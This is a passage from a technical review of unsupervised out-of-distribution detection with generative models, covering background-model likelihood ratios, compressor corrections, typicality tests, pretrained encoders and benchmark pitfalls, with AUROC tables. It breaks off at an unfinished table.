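The figures are AUROCs. Random substitution and Gaussian blur fail on nearly opposite sets of images. Random substitution trains the background model on noisy images, in which neighbouring pixels differ, so the model gives smooth images a relatively low likelihood. Subtracting that low value leaves them with a high score. Dimming a face shrinks the differences between pixels, which would explain why random substitution almost always ranks dimmed faces as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs. A background model trained on blurred images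 gives sharp pen strokes a low likelihood, so Omniglot characters get a low b(x) and a high score.

The same thing happened with two Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the second on images corrupted by random substitutions. Their likelihood ratio scored 0.001 on images of a single flat colour and 0.002 on MNIST digits, both of which are very smooth. The corrupted training data are broader than the originals, as in the Gaussian example where b had a standard deviation of 2, so b doesn't give smooth images enough density to offset what the first model gives them.

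Switching to the ratio can also worsen a detector that already works. With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, likelihood alone detected SVHN images almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the ratio with random substitutions reached an AUROC of only 0.624.

These tests used VAEs and Glow, while the original experiments used PixelCNN++, and the choice of model evidently matters. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN with random substitutions, PixelCNN++ reached 0.931, Glow 0.479 and the VAE 0.050. Choi, Yoon and colleagues picked the settings that worked best on MNIST digits, so other settings might have done better on SVHN. Neither set of experiments shows whether a PixelCNN++ ratio would also fail on dimmed faces or pen strokes.

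### A model of images in general

A background model can also learn from a broad collection of real images, so there is no need to invent a way of corrupting the training data. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that density models learn much the same thing from any set of photographs. They trained a Glow model on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and any two of the models ranked images by likelihood in nearly the same order (rank correlation above 0.96).

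Another experiment showed how little the content of an image affects its likelihood. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each spatial frequency, and phases, which give the position of the patterns. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a person, the result looks like the image that supplied the phases. But under Glow, the likelihoods of the combined images had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases.

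If the common part of the likelihood dominates, subtracting a general model's log-likelihood should leave the small part that is specific to CIFAR-10. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators have since withdrawn. They then fine-tuned a copy on CIFAR-10 and used the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods as the score. This raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.088 to 0.939.

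They also added an outlier loss to the training of the CIFAR-10 model. For an image x′ from the general collection, the loss is

L_o = −λ · log σ((log b(x′) − log p(x′)) / T)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), λ is a weight of 6,000 and T is a temperature of 1,000. The loss treats the difference between the models as evidence that x′ came from the general collection. If both models give x′ the same likelihood, the loss is 0.693λ. If p gives it 3,000 nats less than b does, the loss falls to 0.049λ. The margin loss of Hendrycks and colleagues compares an outlier with a training photograph, whereas this one compares two models on the same image, so the image's smoothness should matter less.

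| OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio | Likelihood with outlier loss | Ratio with outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.433 | 0.833 | 0.918 | 0.924 |

The ratio gives a large gain over plain likelihood, but the outlier loss gives a larger one. After the CIFAR-10 model is trained with this loss, subtracting the background model's log-likelihood at test time improves detection on SVHN but slightly worsens it on the other two datasets. Training still requires the background model because the loss uses its likelihoods. The margin loss performed worse with the same Glow model, averaging 0.795 with plain likelihood, and its training was less stable.

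Schirrmeister and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it needs no class labels. With the outlier loss, it is a form of outlier exposure. Even without the loss, the general model has learned from a million pictures outside the training set, which could include the kinds of object the detector must later flag.

A general model is less useful when the in-distribution and OOD data are both ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the Glow ratio scored 0.528, hardly better than plain likelihood at 0.492. The two datasets differ only in which objects they show, and a model trained on a hundred kinds of object may fit images of another ten almost as well as the general model does.

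The two models' errors also cancel only if they are similar. When Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the log-likelihood of a general PixelCNN++ model from that of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.166. PixelCNN++ assigns much higher likelihoods to photographs than Glow does, but its advantage is smaller on house numbers, so the subtraction lowered the scores of the CIFAR-10 photographs more than those of the outliers. With PixelCNN++ as the CIFAR-10 model and Glow as the general one, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.948. Averaged over nine pairs of datasets, both Glow and PixelCNN++ did best with a general model of the same architecture.

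Starting both models from the same weights also helped. For CIFAR-100, a model fine-tuned from the general model detected out-of-distribution inputs about 6% better than a model trained on CIFAR-100 for twice as long.

A test on MRI scans suggests how closely the broad dataset has to match the domain. One type of scan was in-distribution and three other types were outliers. Plain likelihood scored 0.533, the ratio to the general model of web pictures scored 0.683, and the ratio to a model of all four scan types scored 0.783. The web pictures evidently helped somewhat, even with medical images. But the model of all four types had trained on the same kinds of scan that the detector had to flag, so the highest score is weak evidence of how well the method would detect unforeseen outliers.

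*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) applies the same idea to text. The background model is a pretrained language model, and the first model is a copy fine-tuned on a particular kind of document, such as legal texts. Many organisations already have both, so they can compute the ratio without further training. The method still requires a broad dataset, but the developer of the pretrained model has already collected one and trained on it.

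### A compressor as the background model

A file compressor can act as a background model because every lossless code implies a probability distribution. A lossless compressor has to give each possible image a different file, so it can't make all the files short. If a decoder can always tell where one file ends and the next begins, the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all images is at most 1, where L(x) is the length of x's file in bits. We can therefore treat 2^(−L(x)) as b(x), the probability that the compressor assigns to x, which gives log₂ b(x) = −L(x).

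PNG, a common image format, predicts each pixel value from its neighbours and then compresses the prediction errors. It makes small files from smooth images whatever they show, which is how a background model should behave. The score is

score(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

or the number of bits that the density model saves compared with the compressor. A model trained on CIFAR-10 should save many bits on CIFAR-10 photographs and few on anything else. Dividing both terms by the number of pixel values gives the score in bits per dimension.

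*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* proposes this score and tests it with three compressors. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and FLIF, the newest of the three, as the compressor, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA and from 0.609 to 0.931 on traffic signs. The choice of compressor can make a large difference, although the paper describes the score as parameter-free. When Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST and the outliers were from MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

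The figures for PNG on CIFAR-10 against SVHN are inconsistent. The paper's comparison of compressors gives 0.787, while two other tables give 0.950, the same figure as for FLIF. Later tests support the lower number: Schirrmeister and colleagues got 0.754 with Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.782 with flow matching.

The original authors also told Schirrmeister and colleagues that the in-distribution scores came from training images, not held-out ones. A density model may fit its training images better than new images from the same source, which would make detection look easier than it is. The original paper's control test supports this concern. With Glow and FLIF, CIFAR-10 test images scored as more anomalous than training images with an AUROC of 0.618, while a sound detector should give about 0.5.

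The original tests covered models trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues applied the PNG correction to flow matching models trained on three datasets:

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | With PNG correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
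| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction helped only the two dataset pairs with CIFAR-10 as training data. It made the other four worse, and the average AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Its failure on CelebA against SVHN is surprising, because smooth outliers that get too high a likelihood look like the case it should fix. The AUROC there was 0.077, so in about 92% of random pairs of a face and a house number, the model saved more bits over PNG on the house number, even though it was trained on faces.

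A likely reason is that PNG is a crude model of images. A neural network that has learned how neighbouring pixels relate in one set of photographs can compress many others better than PNG does. How much it saves then depends partly on how much structure PNG misses in each dataset, and this can matter more than whether the network was trained on that dataset. In the decomposition above, KL(Q‖b) is too large. Schirrmeister and colleagues likewise attribute PNG's worse results in their tests to differences between how Glow and PNG represent the common features of images. With Glow trained on SVHN, PNG lowered their AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.983 to 0.744, while the general Glow model raised it to 1.000.

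The PNG correction can also fail on very complex outliers. When Choi, Yoon and colleagues applied it to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on pure noise fell from 1.000 to 0.172. PNG can hardly compress noise, so its files were so long that the VAE's low likelihoods looked high by comparison. The original argument for the correction was that a general compressor should describe an unfamiliar complex image better than a specialised density model can, but here it did not. With Glow, the same correction still detected noise perfectly.

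### What a designer has to supply

A ratio based on corrupted data needs a corruption that destroys what is distinctive about the training set but keeps what that set shares with the outliers. Random substitution is a natural choice for DNA, because real genomes differ partly through mutation. Photographs have no obvious equivalent, and the best choice depends on whether the outliers are smoother or sharper than the training images. The designer also has to train a separate background model for each new training set, and running two models doubles the time to score an input.

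A likelihood ratio against a general model requires a broad dataset from roughly the same domain. The images don't need labels, and Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest that messy data may even help. For language, they suggest Wikipedia text as the general data, and they expect the method to carry over to audio, where sound samples close together in time are strongly related. A suitable dataset may not exist for data from a rare instrument or a private industrial process. One general model can serve many detectors if they all use its architecture, so an organisation that builds several detectors needs to train the general model only once.

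A compressor needs no training and adds very little computation, but it has to compress data from the domain well enough to be a fair comparison for a neural network. Bomatter and colleagues note that unusual data may have no suitable compressor. When several compressors are available, the original paper proposes using whichever gives the shortest file for each input. This made little difference in its image tests, because FLIF almost always gave the shortest file.

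Likelihood regret, a related method for VAEs, compares the trained model with a version refitted to each test input, so it needs no separate background model.

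## Requirements hidden in tuning, testing and pretrained features

A detector trained only on in-distribution data isn't necessarily fully unsupervised, because its designer may have used outliers to choose its settings or built it on features from a network trained on millions of other images. Some detectors also need test inputs to arrive in groups, and a benchmark score can depend on how the experimenters prepared the outliers.

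### Tuning on validation outliers

The likelihood-ratio method of Ren and colleagues does not train on outliers, but its background model has two settings that must be chosen: the corruption rate μ and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Ren and colleagues trained background models with several combinations and kept the one that best separated in-distribution data from a set of validation outliers. For Fashion-MNIST, the validation outliers were NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. For CIFAR-10, they were the CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale. For bacterial DNA, they were the genera discovered from 2011 to 2015. In each case, the final test used different outliers.

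Tuning on separate validation outliers is fairer than tuning on the test outliers, but it assumes that the same settings will suit the outliers the detector meets later. NotMNIST's letters were a sensible guide to MNIST's digits because both are light strokes on a black background. Choosing suitable validation outliers requires some idea of what the later outliers will look like. Ren and colleagues describe their method as completely unsupervised because it uses no class labels, but it isn't unsupervised in the stricter sense, because they used outliers to choose its settings.

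When no validation outliers are available, they propose simulating some by making random substitutions in the in-distribution data. For Fashion-MNIST they replaced 2% of the pixels. These are the validation AUROCs for each combination of settings:

| Weight penalty | NotMNIST, μ = 0.1 | NotMNIST, μ = 0.2 | NotMNIST, μ = 0.3 | Simulated, μ = 0.1 | Simulated, μ = 0.2 | Simulated, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
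| 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

Six of the nine combinations do worse than guessing on NotMNIST. The best combination, μ = 0.3 with a penalty of 100, reached 0.996 on the MNIST test. Ren and colleagues used simulated outliers to choose μ = 0.1 with the same penalty, which scored 0.958 on MNIST's digits but only 0.414 on NotMNIST's letters. They conclude that the settings are easy to tune, but an operator with no real outliers would have seen only the simulated score of 0.989 and had no sign of the failure on letters.

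Simulation worked better for DNA, where the genetic similarity between bacteria suggests how far the outliers should differ from the training data. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that bacteria are on average 96.4% identical at the genus level and 90.1% identical at the family level, so they mutated 10% of the positions. Tuning on these simulated outliers gave the same settings as tuning on the real validation genera. The choice of settings also mattered less than it did for images. Validation AUROC was at least 0.747 for fifteen of the twenty combinations, and the lowest, 0.551, came from 1% corruption with no penalty. With so little corruption, the background model is almost a copy of the first model, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other leaves very little signal.

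### Choosing a model without known anomalies

Network size, latent dimension and training objective raise the same problem. In 2018, Vít Škvára, Tomáš Pevný and Václav Šmídl found that one VAE-based score worked well only if they could tune the model on anomalous data, a result that *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* cites.

Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019), in *Anomaly scores for generative models*, compared tuning with and without known anomalies. They trained up to 280 autoencoders for each split of ten small tabular datasets, varying the layer sizes, the prior and the weights in the training objective. They compared reconstruction error, which measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces an input, with a new score that also includes the density of the latent code. When they used labelled anomalies to pick the best model for each score, the new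 score did better on all ten datasets. When they picked the model with the lowest reconstruction error or the highest training likelihood, it did better on nine.

The ranking of the two scores therefore changed little without the labels. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiment included only easy anomalies, because the experimenters doubted that points in dense regions of normal data should count as anomalies. They also say that tuning on anomalies may be more realistic than it sounds, since operators often have a few examples.

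A model that fits the in-distribution data better isn't reliably better at detection, as the earlier results on generative models showed. An operator with no out-of-distribution examples therefore can't rely on the obvious method of selecting the model with the best fit.

### Testing a whole batch

Some detectors avoid outliers in both training and tuning but need several test inputs from the same source. The typicality test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* takes a batch of M inputs and flags all of them if

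| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H | > ε

where H is the model's entropy, so a batch can fail in either direction. The paper estimates H by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, which worked markedly better in preliminary experiments than averaging over samples drawn from the model. To set ε, it draws many random batches of size M from held-out in-distribution data, computes the left-hand side for each, and takes the value that 99% of them stay below. About 1% of in-distribution batches should then cause a false alarm.

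Averaging helps because it cancels much of the variation between individual images. If one image's negative log-likelihood has standard deviation σ, the average over M independent images has standard deviation σ/√M. The difference between the two sources' mean negative log-likelihoods stays the same, so even a modest difference can be detected in a large enough batch.

Suppose that the negative log-likelihood averages 7,000 nats for in-distribution photographs and 5,000 for house numbers, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,200. When the test uses single images, 99% of photographs fall within 3,091 nats of their average, so it flags anything below 3,909 and detects only 18% of house numbers. When it averages over pairs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 849 and the test detects 41% of house-number pairs. With batches of ten, the standard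 deviation falls to 379, the lower limit rises to 6,023, and the test detects 99.6% of house-number batches.

The measured results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN are close to these invented ones. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged:

| Model | Training data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
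| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

False alarms on in-distribution batches stayed at or below 5% in all these tests.

The NotMNIST rows show how much the results depend on the model. PixelCNN happened to give letters and clothing almost the same distribution of likelihoods, and a test based on the average cannot separate two sources with the same average at any batch size. A slower test that compares richer statistics of the batch with the training data flagged every group of ten, so the batches did contain usable evidence. Glow trained on CelebA had a similar problem with CIFAR images. Their average was even closer to the estimated entropy than that of held-out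 faces, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would have flagged the faces too.

With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test also flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. The paper attributes this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets show different objects. A more likely reason is that their photographs are similar in the low-level detail that dominates likelihood.

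The test works poorly on a mixed stream even when the model separates the two sources well. In the worked example, replacing one photograph in a batch of ten with a house number moves the expected average by only 200 nats. The test flags such a batch about 2% of the time, barely more often than a clean one. If half the batch is house numbers, the test flags it about half the time, but doesn't identify which five images are the house numbers. Different outliers can also cancel out in the average. Five house numbers at 5,000 nats and five very detailed images at 9,000 average exactly 7,000, so the test would usually accept a batch with no in-distribution images.

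Batch tests make more sense when the whole source changes at once, for instance when a hospital replaces a scanner and every later image comes from the new machine. They don't suit a service that has to judge each input separately.

### A batch test without held-out data

To set its threshold, the typicality test needs in-distribution data that the model hasn't trained on. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove this requirement by using a different kind of density model, a probabilistic circuit. The circuit builds a distribution over many variables by repeatedly multiplying and averaging simple distributions over single variables. Each internal node is a probability distribution over some of the variables, such as the pixels in one part of an image.

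For each input, the detector records the likelihoods at many nodes of the circuit. It averages each node's likelihood over the batch and measures the distance between these averages and the ones the circuit predicts. The circuit's structure allows exact computation of both the predicted averages and the expected random variation around them. A formula then gives an approximate threshold without held-out data. For in-distribution batches, the typical squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the batch size, so the detector benefits from averaging just as the typicality test does.

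Bhumika K and colleagues tested it on five tabular datasets, treating one class as in-distribution and each of the others as OOD. Both tests in the table aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Batch size | OOD batches flagged, circuit test | OOD batches flagged, typicality | False alarms, circuit test | False alarms, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
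| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 17.8% | 75.3% |

With a single input, the circuit test flags OOD data about as often as in-distribution data, so it can't tell them apart. It did better on single MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, detecting 41.9% of outliers, but typicality detected 62.4%. With ten digits per batch, the circuit test detected 99.7%.

False alarms rise with batch size because the circuit only approximates the real data. Both tests compare the batch with the model, and in a large enough batch the model's own errors are as detectable as a change of source. On full-size MNIST images, which are harder to model, the circuit test's false-alarm rate with 1,000 images reached 82.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the typicality test, because Bhumika K and colleagues calibrated it on samples from the circuit. Calibrating it on real held-out data,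 as in the original procedure, would have accounted for the model's errors and prevented many of its false alarms. Omitting held-out data is therefore safe only if the model is very accurate or the batches are small. The circuit test also handles only discrete variables so far.

### Features from a pretrained encoder

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a shorter list of numbers, called its features or embedding. A designer can fit a density model to these features instead of to raw pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues traced much of the failure of flows to coupling layers that predict pixels from their neighbours. Features are an attractive input for flows because they have no neighbouring pixels, and because a good encoder has already discarded much of the fine detail that dominates the likelihood of an image.

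The density model still trains only on in-distribution data, but the encoder has usually trained on a far larger collection. It has learned which differences between images matter, including differences that never occur in the in-distribution data. A density model fitted to photographs of cats and trucks therefore uses a representation that already separates dogs, furniture and handwriting. Auxiliary outliers and general background models supply the same kind of knowledge, but with a pretrained encoder, somebody else collected the data, often years earlier and for another purpose.

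An encoder without this wider training can be almost unable to distinguish new kinds of object from familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a small network on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs, which the training task had not required it to tell from cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, a simpler version of Mahalanobis++, scored an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

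Wider pretraining helps, but slowly. The same paper compares how well twelve networks, which differ in size and training data, separate ordinary ImageNet pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar pictures of other objects. For each network, it trains a linear classifier on features from both sets, which no real detector could do, and treats the result as the best that any detector using those features could achieve. Even for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95. This is only an estimate of the limit, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

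Actual detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier, largely because they had no information about which features to use. For four networks trained on ImageNet, the experimenters used both in-distribution data and outliers to select the directions in feature space that best distinguished the outliers, and discarded the rest. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on pictures of textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Feature selection is thus another setting that a designer can tune on validation outliers, with the same risk that it won't suit the outliers the detector encounters in use.

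The encoder may also have trained on the test outliers. Pretraining data drawn from a large part of the public internet probably includes most of the kinds of object in a standard benchmark, and perhaps some of the same images. The experimenter can truthfully report that the detector had no outliers in training, even though the encoder had already learned to recognise them. The benchmark then measures how well the detector handles objects that were missing from the density model's training data but not from the encoder's.

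This matters less if the real outliers will be everyday objects, because the encoder will have learned those too and the benchmark score may be a fair forecast. The score is a poor forecast of how well the detector will catch defects on a private production line or unusual readings from a new instrument. The CLIP detector described earlier, for example, did far worse on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10 classes. The same objection doesn't apply to the DINOv2 result, because any overlap would have made the task easier, and the error remained anyway.

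Even if exact duplicates were removed from the test set, the encoder's training data would still include other pictures of the same objects. A stricter test would retrain the encoder without the outlier classes, which takes a lot of compute, or use outliers that didn't exist when the encoder's training data was collected. The DNA benchmark already splits bacteria by discovery date, and a similar split would work for encoders with a known training cut-off date.

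### Resizing the images

Experimenters have to resize the images in two datasets to the same dimensions before they can compare them, and this step alone can decide the result. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) presents DiffPath, which scores an image by the path that a diffusion model traces between the image and noise. DiffPath's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank images instead of enlarging them.

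Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 64 × 64 increases the number of pixels from 1,024 to 4,096. At least three-quarters of the new values must be interpolated from existing pixels, so the enlarged image is smooth at the finest scale, whatever it shows. Photographs of faces taken at a higher resolution have real detail at that scale. A detector can separate the two sets almost perfectly using this difference alone, without using any difference between faces and trucks. Shrinking the face photographs removes the difference in smoothness. It also removes some real detail, but a fall to chance level suggests that the detector had been using little besides smoothness.

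Bomatter and colleagues therefore shrink the larger images in their experiments. Published AUROCs for dataset pairs with different original resolutions aren't comparable unless the experimenters resized the images in the same way.

### Keeping auxiliary and test outliers apart

Outlier exposure can produce misleading scores if the auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers too closely. The detector may then learn quirks of particular datasets, such as the noise of one sensor, and recognise them in the test. Using different datasets for training and testing prevents the most direct form of this leakage, but datasets from similar sensors may still share such quirks.

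*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses a stricter rule for which outliers a detector may train on. Its benchmark contains 158 datasets of measurements over time, including heart recordings, body movements and sound. Each dataset serves in turn as the in-distribution data. Other datasets of the same type are near outliers, and those of different types are far outliers. A detector tested on near outliers may use only far outliers in training, and vice versa. For example, if the in-distribution data are heart recordings, a detector tested on other heart recordings can use sound and movement data as training outliers.

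Lunardi and colleagues measure the share of outliers that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution data. Their own detector uses class labels and compares features of the signal over time with features of its frequencies. The table also includes a version that blends samples to make the auxiliary outliers more varied. Lower figures are better:

| Outliers wrongly accepted | Single-channel, near | Single-channel, far | Multichannel, near | Multichannel, far |
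|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary outliers | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |
| With auxiliary outliers | 12.56% | 1.90% | 4.94% | 4.21% |
| With blended outliers | 12.54% | 1.92% | 4.88% | 3.03% |

Under this rule, auxiliary outliers bring only small gains, and without blending they make the detector worse on far multichannel outliers. The training outliers in that case come from the near group, which is small and not very diverse, and this may be why blending helped. Classification also got slightly worse, with the F1 score falling from 82.5% to 79.1% on single-channel data.

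Standard outlier exposure did much worse. It wrongly accepted 72.6% of near single-channel outliers, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary classifier scored the same way. Part of the large gains reported for images may therefore depend on auxiliary outliers that resemble the test outliers. The time-series results can't establish this, because the signals, networks and tasks also differ from those in the image experiments. A direct test would train the same detector twice, once with auxiliary outliers from the tested group and once without, and compare the scores.

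Resizing may also make some of the benchmark's far outliers easy to detect, as it did with enlarged photographs. Lunardi and colleagues use linear interpolation to stretch or compress every outlier series to the length of the in-distribution series. Lengths in the single-channel collection range from 15 to 2,844 points, and a 15-point series stretched to 2,844 points becomes 14 straight lines of about 200 points each. When an outlier has too few channels, they copy existing ones, and a detector could use the identical channels to identify it. Training also stretches cropped pieces of the in-distribution series, but these are at least three-quarters of the original length, so the detector is trained only on mild interpolation.

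## Detectors that use one model and in-distribution data

Some detectors use only one generative model and need only in-distribution data for training and tuning. They measure properties such as how far the likelihood is from its usual value or what kind of noise the model maps an image to, rather than relying on the likelihood alone. The best score about 0.95 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where likelihood often scores about 0.1. In the few experiments that use the same models and data for both, the best single-model detectors beat ensembles on average. No such experiment compares them with detectors trained on auxiliary outliers.

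### Doing no worse than likelihood

Researchers usually design a new score to fix the pairs of datasets on which likelihood fails. Li and colleagues point out that such a score may do worse on the pairs where likelihood already works. They call a score S incrementally effective if

E_P[S] − E_Q[S] ≥ E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p]

with P and Q as before. An operator who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't choose the better score for each case, so a remedy should ideally meet this condition on every pair.

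The inequality is a poor measure by itself, because multiplying a score by ten makes its gap ten times larger without changing how the score ranks inputs. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by comparing AUROCs.

### Typicality for a single input

The typicality test described earlier for batches also works on a single input. The score is then the absolute difference between the input's negative log-likelihood and the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. This needs no extra model and almost no extra computation.

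A simple calculation shows what it can achieve. Suppose the log-likelihoods of both sources follow normal distributions with the same spread, and likelihood alone has an AUROC of a. Typicality then has an AUROC of

a² + (1 − a)²

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the flow matching model of Bomatter and colleagues has a = 0.105, so the formula gives 0.81, and they measured 0.790. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, a = 0.980, so the formula gives 0.96, and they measured 0.954. Under these assumptions, typicality always does worse than likelihood when a is between 0.5 and 1, because it flags in-distribution images with unusually high likelihood. It therefore fails Li and colleagues' test on the pairs where likelihood works.

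Real datasets can also differ in the spread of their log-likelihoods. If the outliers had the same average log-likelihood as the training data but half the spread, they would look more typical than the training data, and the AUROC would be only 0.30. Something similar happens with CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where typicality scored 0.421. The two likelihood distributions overlap heavily, and CelebA's is narrower.

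Results also depend on the density model. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, Kim and Yoon got 0.887 from typicality with ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual networks, but only 0.493 with Glow. They also tested a version that measures how far the latent vector lies from the Gaussian shell. When ResFlow was trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST supplied the outliers, this version scored 0.006, compared with 0.979 for likelihood.

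### Density of states estimation

Density of states estimation (DoSE), which Warren Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, checks several statistics of the model at once. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the latent vector and the volume term. An outlier might have an ordinary total log-likelihood but an unusual combination of the other two statistics.

The detector first computes each statistic for a sample of training images. It then estimates each statistic's density by averaging small Gaussians centered at the observed values. For a test image, it adds the log densities of the three values, and a low total marks the image as OOD. Adding the log densities treats the statistics as independent, but the log-likelihood is exactly the sum of the other two statistics, so the score counts some evidence twice.

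DoSE requires no second model, but it does require likelihoods for the training sample. Bomatter and colleagues used 10,000 images, which would take about an hour at the speed they report. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, DoSE's AUROC was only slightly higher than typicality's on SVHN (0.802) and CelebA (0.432). The improvement was larger on 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 image, where DoSE averaged 0.78 and typicality 0.69.

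Both methods share a weakness that their AUROCs don't show. Bomatter and colleagues looked at the 150 most suspicious images in the SVHN test and found that most were in-distribution CIFAR-10 photographs, many of them simple images with high likelihood. A threshold strict enough to limit false alarms would have caught few of the SVHN house numbers.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues proposed another check in 2024, based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can vary while staying in a region of high density. A region can have very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is narrow in many directions.

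Suppose region A contains nearly all of a model's probability and has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions. Region B contains one millionth of the probability and is half as wide in 50 of those directions. Being narrower multiplies B's peak density by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so its peak is still about a billion times higher than A's. A detector that uses likelihood would therefore rate an image at the centre of B as extremely normal, even though the model would almost never generate an image from B.

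The detector flags images with low likelihood and images with high likelihood but low local dimension. It uses one model and no outliers. For a normalizing flow, estimating the dimension requires the full matrix of derivatives between the latent vector and the image. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Bomatter and colleagues describe computing it as manageable for Glow but prohibitive for modern flow matching models, and they don't include the method in their experiments.

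### Correcting a variational autoencoder

Likelihood regret, which Zhisheng Xiao, Qing Yan and Yali Amit proposed in 2020, measures how much a VAE's likelihood for an image improves after some further optimisation on that image alone:

regret(x) = log p_refitted(x) − log p(x)

The model has already been trained on in-distribution images, so refitting it to one of them should raise that image's likelihood only a little. Refitting it to an unfamiliar image should raise the likelihood more. As in other likelihood ratios, subtracting the original log-likelihood from the refitted one should cancel the advantage of smooth images. The refitted model serves as the second model in the ratio, so none has to be trained separately, but the detector has to run an optimisation for every input.

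Li and colleagues' own method, Resultant, makes two corrections to the VAE's likelihood. The first replaces the standard Gaussian prior that a VAE compares each latent code with, because the codes of training images don't match that prior exactly and the prior may also cover codes from outliers. After the VAE is trained, Resultant fits a small recurrent network to the training images' codes and uses the resulting distribution as the new prior.

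The second correction adjusts for image complexity. Resultant uses a singular value decomposition to approximate an image as a sum of simple patterns, and counts the patterns needed to reach a fixed accuracy. If the reference count for the training data is 20, an image that needs 20 patterns gets a complexity score of 1, and an image that needs 10 or 30 gets 0.5. The detector rescales this score and adds it to the log-likelihood, which penalises images simpler or more complex than the reference.

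The two corrections help on different pairs. Changing the prior raised the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.235 to 0.897, but only from 0.249 to 0.396 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The complexity correction gave 0.341 and 0.878 on the same two pairs. This table compares the combination with other methods that use VAEs:

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Resultant | WAIC, five VAEs | Background-model ratio |
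|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
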